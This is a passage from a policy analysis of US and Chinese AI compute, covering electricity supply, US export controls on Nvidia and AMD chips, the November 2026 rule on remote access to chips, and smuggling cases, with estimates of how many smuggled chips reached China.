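The existing grid could also supply more. S&P Global reports that US coal plants and the main type of gas plant ran at 50% to 55% of capacity over the past decade. Supply is tight mainly on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so data centres that cut their use at those times could connect without new power plants. A Duke University study, reported by Mother Jones (2025), found that cutting annual use by 0.5% would make room for nearly 100 GW of new demand. Ostrovsky puts the figure at 76 GW for a 0.25%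 cut, equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year.

CSIS, by contrast, says the country has effectively no spare capacity. It counts the capacity available at peak demand, while the Duke study assumes that data centres will use less power then, so the dispute is mostly over whether they can and will cut back. Ostrovsky concedes that they would already be doing so if it were easy, and proposals to solve the technical problems are at an early stage.

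The evidence favours the view that American power limits are a matter of cost and delay, but when sales grow this fast, delay can leave a large share of compute idle. About 60% of all compute is less than a year old, so if every chip waited a year for power, only about 40% would be running.

### Why China can use less efficient chips

By the figures in the table, an Ascend 910C needs about twice as much power as a B200 for the same computing performance. The difference may be larger in use. In tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, which would raise its power use from 920 W to about 1,170 W per H100e. Whole Huawei systems probably compare even worse, because they need more chips, and so more networking, for the same work. Huawei's newer chips may be more efficient, but Nvidia's newer chips are too.

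China can supply the extra power its less efficient chips need because the amount is small. At the 910C's rated efficiency, the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 (about 900,000 H100e) would need about 2.1 GW of site power, while B200s with the same total computing power would need 1 GW. The difference of about 1.1 GW is roughly what even the United States has added in generating capacity every month since 2010, and China has the world's largest power system.

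Fortune (2025) reports that Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured China's AI hubs and wrote that people there "treated energy availability as a given". One visitor's account is weak evidence about a national grid, but Chinese policy also suggests that power is not the main constraint. Spencer and Singh report that senior officials, including the president, have warned against overinvestment in data centres, and that developers have recently cancelled many projects.

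More electricity would therefore add little to China's compute at present, while more chips would add a great deal. If BIS licensed three million H200s, the quantity in the Council on Foreign Relations' estimate, the chips would need about 5 GW, since an H200 draws about as much power as an H100. All the AI chips in China at the end of 2025, about 1.8 million H100e including smuggled ones, needed 3 to 4 GW on the same assumptions. China would have to more than double the power it supplies to AI chips, but the increase would be small relative to its grid.

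Electricity supply therefore does not itself protect the American lead. China's advantage in electricity has had little effect so far because fabrication limits and export controls keep chips scarce in China. But China has already built much of the grid it would need, so if either barrier weakened, it could put the additional chips to use with little delay.

The American build-out also depends partly on China. Data centres need transformers and power electronics, and the IEA notes that some of this equipment relies on critical inputs from a few producers, notably China. Trade restrictions have already affected critical minerals and batteries for data centres.

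### Building data centres abroad

Companies that cannot get power in one place can build in another, and many are doing so within the United States. CSIS expects data-centre capacity to more than double in 29 states, and Louisiana and Mississippi, which had none, have attracted projects of several gigawatts.

Some of the demand may also go abroad. IFP argues that staying at the frontier will probably require 5 GW clusters within five years, and doubts that the United States can build fast enough to keep that computing at home. CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* also identifies consequences for American partnerships with energy-rich allies. According to Spencer and Singh, developers have proposed almost 10 GW of data centres in the Middle East and more than 6 GW in Southeast Asia, where Malaysia is a key driver of growth.

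Power is only one possible reason for these projects. Malaysia offers incentives to data-centre operators, and governments in both regions want computing capacity of their own. Most of the gigawatt-scale proposals are at a very early stage. But if even a fifth of the Southeast Asian capacity were completed and held B200s, it would provide about 1.1 million H100e, roughly as much as Chinese companies were renting abroad at the end of 2025.

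Chips in a foreign data centre are harder to supervise, even under a BIS licence, because American officials need the host country's cooperation to inspect the site. Those officials may find it harder to learn who owns the operator, whether the chips are still there, and whether Chinese customers are renting them. When an American cloud company builds in Malaysia because it cannot get power in Virginia, it adds to the compute that American companies own, but it may also add to the compute that Chinese developers can use.

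## What do the export controls forbid, and which legal routes have they left open?

US export controls require a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to China. Since 2023 they have also required a licence to send such chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operates. American law also covers foreign products made with American technology, including the chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

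Chinese companies have still obtained a great deal of computing power without breaking these rules. Nvidia designed chips for them that fell just below the limits. Data centres in Southeast Asia rented them chips they could not buy. Since December 2025, the US government has also allowed direct sales of one of Nvidia's stronger models. BIS has closed several of the gaps, but only after companies had used them for roughly one to three years.

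### Chips designed to fall below the limits

BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. BIS included the speed of data exchange because training depends on it.

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia slowed the chip's links to 400 GB/s and sold it in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100, which became the H800. Both chips did the arithmetic that AI models use as fast as the originals, and Chinese companies could buy them legally for about a year. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

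In October 2023, BIS replaced its link-speed test with one based on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its dies in square millimetres. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its links. So did a chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 if its density was at least 5.92. Without the density test, a designer could have split a powerful processor into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and let the customer reconnect them.

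The table shows how the two rules treated Nvidia's chips.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Licence for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

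BIS also required sellers to notify it before exporting weaker chips that fell in what Mondaq calls a "gray zone." This zone began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. Nvidia designed the H20 to avoid the zone. The chip's TPP of 2,368 is about 1% below the first limit, and its density is about 9% below the second.

Neither test counted memory, so Nvidia could keep the H20 strong at inference by giving it 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the H100. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million H20s, which amount to only 225,000 H100 equivalents, but that unit leaves out memory bandwidth.

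In its October 2023 rules, BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, partly to stop buyers from routing chips to China through other countries. It left out most of Southeast Asia's data-centre markets.

### The H20 licence requirement and its reversal

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence because of the speed of its memory and links. Such a letter takes effect at once for the company that receives it, so BIS did not have to publish a new threshold first. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

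The policy lasted about three months. In July, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal over magnets made with rare earths, a group of metals whose refining China dominates. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from sales of the chip in China.

Few sales followed. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "back doors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied putting there. Chinese officials also urged companies to avoid the chip. An American licence therefore doesn't guarantee a sale, because the Chinese government can still stop it.

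### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried a much broader approach in its last week. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with large exceptions. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners whose companies could receive chips without a licence. BIS would normally approve applications for many other countries until each reached a cap.

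Small customers could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence. Large cloud companies from the United States and its allies could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. The rule also covered the parameters of the most advanced closed AI models.

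The caps would have limited the growth of data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, whoever their customers were. But in May 2025, days before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it considered too complex and bad for American innovation. Nvidia had warned that the rule would push other countries towards Chinese suppliers.

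BIS did not formally repeal or replace the rule until November 2026. Meanwhile, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, data-centre capacity spread in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent it to train and run models.

The announcement also left some exporters unsure which older rules still applied. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026) reports that BIS had to confirm on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 licence requirement still covered Chinese companies' operations abroad. That guidance dealt with sending chips to Chinese companies and did not settle whether a foreign data centre could keep the chips and rent them out.

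### Licensed sales of the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, but more memory and faster access to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously presumed that it would refuse applications to export the H200 to China. In January 2026 it began to consider them case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

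The change applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of 20,919. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are far above the limit.

According to the Federal Register (2026), exporters must certify that American customers have enough of the product and will not lose factory capacity to production for China. An independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States. The law firm Pillsbury adds that buyers must have procedures to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, and that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers.

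Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in a 2026 BIS press release that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia similarly argues that Chinese developers who write their software for American chips will keep buying them, leaving Huawei with less money to invest in better chips of its own. Critics quoted by Reuters reply that the sales would help China to modernise its armed forces and reduce the American lead.

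Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the policy would reduce the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. Comparing the H20 with a chip that has a TPP of about 56,000, close to that of Nvidia's B300, gives the first ratio, and comparing the H200 with the same chip gives the second.

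Nvidia's argument depends on whether the imports would replace Chinese chips or add to them. At present they would mostly add to them, because memory supply and SMIC's yields limit Huawei's output, and a Chinese developer short of compute has reason to buy both. The argument may become stronger around 2028, when SemiAnalysis expects Chinese memory production to be much larger and Huawei might have chips it could not sell.

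### How many chips has BIS approved?

Export licence applications are normally confidential. In November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal powers to publish applications for Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) states that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000, or about 26%. Reuters reports that these figures cover December 2025 to May 2026.

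The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Both have disputed that description. The committee also alleges that some of Nvidia's applications relied on intermediaries that may be fronts for smuggling.

The committee's figure of 879,000 covers approved sales. It is an upper limit on deliveries under those licences, because a company might not ship everything it has permission to sell, and Chinese buyers might not be free to import it.

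That limit is high. If every approved chip were an H200, together they would equal about 880,000 H100e, roughly what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. They would raise China's total from 1.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, to about 2.7 million. The American lead would fall from about eight to one to under six to one, if the American stock were still what it was at the end of 2025. The actual effect would be smaller, because the United States has added much more compute since, and some of the approved AMD chips may be weaker than an H200.

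BIS could approve more, but the volume cap limits how many. If all 3.4 million requested chips were H200s, American customers would first have to receive 6.8 million of them. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make only 5.9 million AI chips of all kinds in 2026. Still, the companies have asked for more chips than the three million H200s in the Council on Foreign Relations' estimate, so a sale of that size is no longer just hypothetical.

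### Why Chinese companies could rent chips abroad

Export controls traditionally apply when goods, software or technical information change hands, but a customer who rents a chip over a network receives none of these. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

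The October 2023 rule restricted exports of chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not make clear whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" the Chinese company that rented it. Most of the industry assumed it was not. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at foreign data centres larger than 10 MW, but this was guidance on spotting suspicious customers and did not prohibit rental.

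Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Import figures cannot show how much of the chips' computing capacity Chinese companies used. Some of the chips served local or American customers, and smugglers may have moved others to China. US authorities have spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, smuggled chips to China.

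ChinaTalk's rough estimate of just over 1 million H100e is therefore still the best available figure for rentals.

Renting also let Chinese companies use Blackwell chips, which BIS has not allowed Nvidia to sell in China. But a foreign operator could cut them off, whereas a chip in a Chinese data centre keeps working whatever BIS decides. Leakage through rental is therefore easier to stop, if BIS can identify the customers.

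### How the rule of November 2026 works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted against rental on 19 November 2026, when its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. As an interim final rule, it applied at once, and BIS will consider comments afterwards, until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale sees this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

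The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. In H100s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

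National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s, or five of its 72-chip racks, would also exceed the limit. The limit is low, since 758 H100s need only about 1.3 MW by the site-power figures given earlier, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a single customer more than twice as many each year without a licence.

The threshold applies to the total computing power that a data centre supplies to these companies, whatever the size of the site. A centre with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese customers and remain below the threshold, while a centre with 2,000 would exceed it by renting 800 to them.

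An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing chips among several buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites connected so that they operate as a single pool. The connection can be digital or physical. To supply 1 million H100e without a licence, operators would need more than 1,300 unlinked data centres, each just below the limit. Small-scale rental can continue, but rental on the scale that ChinaTalk estimates would require licences.

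An exporter may need a licence even if the data centre buying its chips has no Chinese customers, for example if a Singapore company rents the chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company. The exporter therefore has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the restricted use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

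The rule also applies to chips already abroad. When a data centre starts using its chips for restricted customers, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission, even though the chips have not moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that exporters must now warn recipients about this requirement when they sell chips without a licence.

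Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS will decide case by case. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out that BIS has not explained how it will judge applications, or what happens to a centre that applies in time but receives no answer by the deadline.

### What the new rule still allows

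Chinese companies can still rent chips in the United States. The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, and a chip in an American data centre has not left the country. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover such rentals. American authorities can at least inspect such a site and order its operator to stop, which they cannot easily do in Malaysia.

The rules also exempt commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and the customer may use the chips for nothing else. This could matter a good deal to Chinese e-commerce and social media companies with many users abroad. But the same chips can also train a chatbot, so enforcing the restriction depends on accurate reports from the exporter and BIS's ability to check them.

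Licences could leave a larger opening than either of these. If BIS approves most of the applications it receives by February, the rule will give it information about Chinese rentals without reducing them much. If it refuses them all, and Chinese companies find no replacement, the compute they can use would fall by about 1 million H100e. By ChinaTalk's figures for the end of 2025, that would raise the American lead from about 5:1 to about 8:1. The 879,000 chips that BIS approved for direct sale could undo most of that gain if all of them were H200s and reached China.

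### Is the new rule lawful, and does it apply to the past?

BIS bases the rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises it to regulate exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale doubts that the act clearly covers computing services. The firm points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given the agency power over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill, and a company challenging the rule in court could cite BIS's support as evidence that the agency thought it lacked that power.

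The defence would probably be that BIS is still regulating the chips, since an exporter needs permission to send hardware for a particular use and BIS has long restricted exports by use. This argument is strongest for new shipments and weaker for a data centre that lawfully imported its chips years ago and has only taken on a new customer.

BIS also now says that the October 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company had remote use of more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. On this reading, some rentals that the industry considered lawful were violations, and BIS advises the companies involved to report themselves.

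The older rule has no 12 million TPP threshold, so it can also apply to small sites. A data centre that has 500 H100s and rents 300 to one Chinese company is below the new threshold, but that company is renting more than 50% of its chips. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this interpretation, given BIS's earlier advice about computing services. Until a court decides, it is fairest to describe the past rentals as apparently lawful under the rules as BIS then enforced them.

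### Five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher in these countries than in most. The change brings the number of destinations to which all such exports need a licence to about 45.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in the five new countries, as long as the supplier sends BIS a detailed report every month. Amazon or Microsoft could therefore keep equipping data centres in Malaysia without a licence, but would need one if a site supplied more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. The exemption favours American cloud companies over local ones and probably gives BIS more reliable records.

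The United Arab Emirates has separate terms. Most shipments there need a licence, which BIS grants by default, but operators it has approved in advance do not need one.

BIS can add countries to the list, and says it may penalise any that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. This is meant to discourage data-centre companies from moving to another convenient country, as many did after 2023. It also strains relations with several partner governments that the United States wants to keep buying American technology.

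### Chinese designs made in foreign factories

A Chinese company that cannot buy an Nvidia chip might instead design its own and have TSMC make it, which would avoid the low yields at SMIC. The controls forbid this arrangement for advanced AI chips, but a foundry cannot always tell what a chip is for or who ordered it. TSMC made large numbers of dies for a Chinese design company before it discovered in 2024 that some had ended up in Huawei's Ascend processors.

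The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. They can do so, for instance, if BIS has approved the designer, or if a trusted packaging company confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be a powerful processor.

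The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the designer is in China, in another country where AI chips require a licence, or in one of the five newly added countries. A Chinese company can no longer get easier access to a foundry by opening a design office in Singapore.

Foundries and packagers also need a licence to send a controlled AI chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither "approved" by BIS nor "authorized" under the rule. Only companies from certain countries can be authorised. Holland & Knight warn that designers based in Israel are not eligible, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The measure is aimed at Chinese front companies, but it also affects designers in a friendly country.

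### The suspended rule on subsidiaries

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a security or foreign-policy risk, and exporters need a licence to send them American goods. For years, the restrictions did not automatically extend to a listed company's subsidiaries, so the company could buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list.

On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any company that listed organisations own by 50% or more. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that indirect ownership counts, and that BIS adds together the shares of several listed owners. For example, if two listed companies each own 25% of another company, the rule covers that company.

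The rule was in force for about six weeks. After trade talks that led to an agreement in Busan, South Korea, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025. The two governments extended the truce in September 2026, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. The rule will then return automatically unless BIS acts again.

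The suspension of the subsidiaries rule has a limited effect on AI chips, because the 2023 controls already apply to every company with a Chinese parent, listed or not. The rule matters more for goods that need a licence only because of who is buying them, including some chipmaking equipment and parts.

### China's objections and countermeasures

The Chinese government rejects the security case for the controls. When BIS issued the October 2022 rules, the Foreign Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to suppress Chinese companies and preserve its technological dominance. China filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization (WTO) that December. The United States replied that the WTO is not the place to settle national security issues.

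American policy has given China some evidence for this argument. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) observes that the government increasingly uses export controls as a tool of foreign policy, where it once used them mainly for national security. Taking a share of H20 revenue and suspending the subsidiaries rule as part of a trade deal both fit that description. The American reply is that a government can bargain over the details of a control and still have a genuine security reason for it.

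China's most effective countermeasure has been its control of rare earths. Manufacturers need them for strong magnets, and some chipmaking machines also contain them. In October 2025, soon after BIS published the subsidiaries rule, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and that it would review applications connected with advanced chips case by case. These rules resembled the American ones on foreign products made with American technology.

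Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes an exchange in which the United States suspended the subsidiaries rule and China suspended its restrictions on rare earths. The main controls on AI chips stayed in place, so China's leverage has so far only delayed an expansion of them. The H20 reversal suggests that this leverage can sometimes achieve more than a delay.

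China has also put individual American companies on lists. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to 16 American organisations, and barred 11 from trading with China or making new investments there. Both measures are suspended under the same truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) report that the Commerce Ministry extended the suspensions for two months from 10 November, so they expire at about the same time as the American one.

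## How are chips smuggled into China, and how many have got through?

Smugglers usually buy restricted AI chips through a company in a country where the purchase is legal, then send them on to China without the licence that US law requires. Epoch AI's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 they had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, which would be about a third of all the compute in China. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much investigators and journalists have missed.

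### From the chip designer to the data centre

After TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, server makers such as Supermicro and Dell build them into servers, usually with eight H100s in each. A server may pass through a distributor and one or more resellers before it reaches a data centre. According to the news site Tom's Hardware, Nvidia does not sell most of its data-centre GPUs directly to the companies that use them.

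Companies in this chain know their own customers better than their customers' customers. A server maker can ask a buyer who will use the servers and where, but it may have only the buyer's documents as evidence. Until November 2026, most sales to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand needed no licence, so BIS did not review them in advance. Oversight is weakest after delivery, when the new owner can resell the servers or move them to another country without telling the server maker. Once the chips are in China, dealers can advertise them openly because selling them there is legal.

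*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, models two main smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small quantities of chips from resellers and re-export them. In the second, smugglers set up a working cloud company in a third country, which buys large quantities from server makers or chip designers, keeps some, and sends the rest to China. The cloud company is probably harder to detect, since it has a real data centre and a plausible reason to order thousands of chips.

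### The Supermicro indictment

The largest case to reach a court involves servers from Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* identifies them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023.

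Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, and that people working with the defendants repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, the $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought in 2024 and 2025. The only specific value prosecutors give for the servers that went to China is at least $510 million, for late April to mid-May 2025. They also allege that most of the company's other orders went to China, because the company had no room to store or use so many servers.

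Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared for inspections by filling a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers and using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them. Security cameras recorded the work. When a Commerce Department officer came to check on servers that had already gone to China, Sun allegedly made false statements about them. Inspectors who only count machines and read their serial numbers could miss this kind of fraud.

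In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, Sun is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027, Liaw has pleaded not guilty and was due to go on trial on 2 November, and Chang is a fugitive. The article also reports a claim that a Thai company passed the servers on to Alibaba, which denies receiving banned chips.

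Supermicro is not a defendant. In August, after an independent review, the company said its current senior managers had not known of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

The evidence about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, is less direct. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Thairath, a Thai news outlet, attributes these figures to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that Bloomberg analysed. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

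The gap does not prove that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Some of the missing chips might have been in storage, in transit, or at a site that Nvidia had not catalogued. Megaspeed also rented chips to Chinese customers, including Alibaba, as US rules then allowed. If the missing chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies rented them, they belong in the estimate of rented compute, not smuggled compute.

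US authorities opened their investigation in 2024. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List 17 months later, on 23 November 2026, and said it would review any licence application with a presumption of denial. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes Republican Senator Pete Ricketts as saying the department needed to explain the delay.

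BIS said it listed the companies because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, according to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. This is a much lower standard than proof that they diverted chips. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Alibaba, which has a Singapore unit on the list, denies ever diverting restricted chips.

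How much the listing adds is also disputed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that BIS left out a designation that would have extended the listing to more foreign-made products, which could matter because Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. If so, the omission matters mainly for weaker chips.

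### The Earthmade arrest

On 1 October 2026 federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a technology company near Los Angeles. According to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), he faces three counts over servers worth more than $300 million: conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. No court has yet tested the allegations.

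Prosecutors say that Lui and others gave manufacturers false documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight companies send the servers on to China. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, for about $7.6 million. The packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, but soon afterwards one of Lui's alleged partners emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Two shipping companies based in Malaysia also paid Earthmade more than $176 million in the first ten months of 2024, according to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026).

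The 27 servers in that order cost about $281,000 each, or $35,000 per chip if each held eight. At that price, the $300 million involved in the whole case would buy roughly 8,500 H100s. The total in H100e would probably be lower, because some of the servers contained the older A100.

Most of the other prosecutions are smaller. Hao Global sent 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China, in a case that ended in a plea deal. The Justice Department has charged four people with exporting GPUs through Malaysia and Thailand, helped by a company called Janford. Epoch AI counts only 400 A100s in that case. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes a separate indictment over servers ordered for a company in Thailand and allegedly bound for China.

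### From known cases to an estimate

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many chips had been smuggled into China by counting them at two stages. Its "diversion" count covers chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and its "resale" count covers chips on sale in China. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two counts should be similar.

The diversion count starts from allegations by prosecutors and journalists about chips diverted in 2024 and 2025. These allegations involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for 111,000, together almost 90% of the total. If Megaspeed's missing chips never went to China, the total would fall to about 171,000 H100e.

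To allow for cases that nobody has discovered, Epoch divides by a detection rate, the share of all smuggled compute that has come to light:

total smuggled = alleged amount ÷ detection rate

The table applies this to the full 282,000 H100e, before any allowance for false or exaggerated allegations.

| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 |
| 25% | 1,130,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 |
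| 80% | 350,000 |

The same allegations can therefore imply anything from 350,000 to 2.8 million H100e. Epoch gives two 90% ranges for the detection rate, 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note. The discrepancy affects the lower end of the smuggling estimate most. The central value is about 25% in both places and comes from studies of other crimes, which put the detection rate at about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch expects a higher rate for chip smuggling than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

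Epoch's own total is lower than the table suggests because it also discounts the allegations. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then takes off about another 20% for inaccurate reporting. A rough version of the calculation uses the midpoint for each case:

| | H100e |
|---|---|
| Supermicro, 75% of 141,000 | 106,000 |
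| Megaspeed, 50% of 111,000 | 56,000 |
| All other cases | 30,000 |
| Total | 192,000 |
| After the 20% reduction | 153,000 |
| Divided by a 25% detection rate | 610,000 |

Epoch repeats this calculation many times, drawing a random value for each input from its range (a Monte Carlo simulation). The median result is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Dividing every case by the same detection rate may overstate the total. At 25% detection, undiscovered schemes would account for about 400,000 of the 530,000 H100e, nearly three times the full amount alleged in the Supermicro case. Investigators are probably more likely to notice a scheme as large as the one alleged in that case than a dealer moving a few dozen servers, so the detection rate for the largest cases, which make up most of the count, may be well above 25%.

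On the other hand, cases can take years to emerge. The Earthmade servers allegedly left the United States in 2023 and 2024, but the arrest came five months after Epoch published its estimate. Unless the servers overlap with deals Epoch had already counted, they would raise the alleged total by as much as 3%.

### Counting sellers inside China

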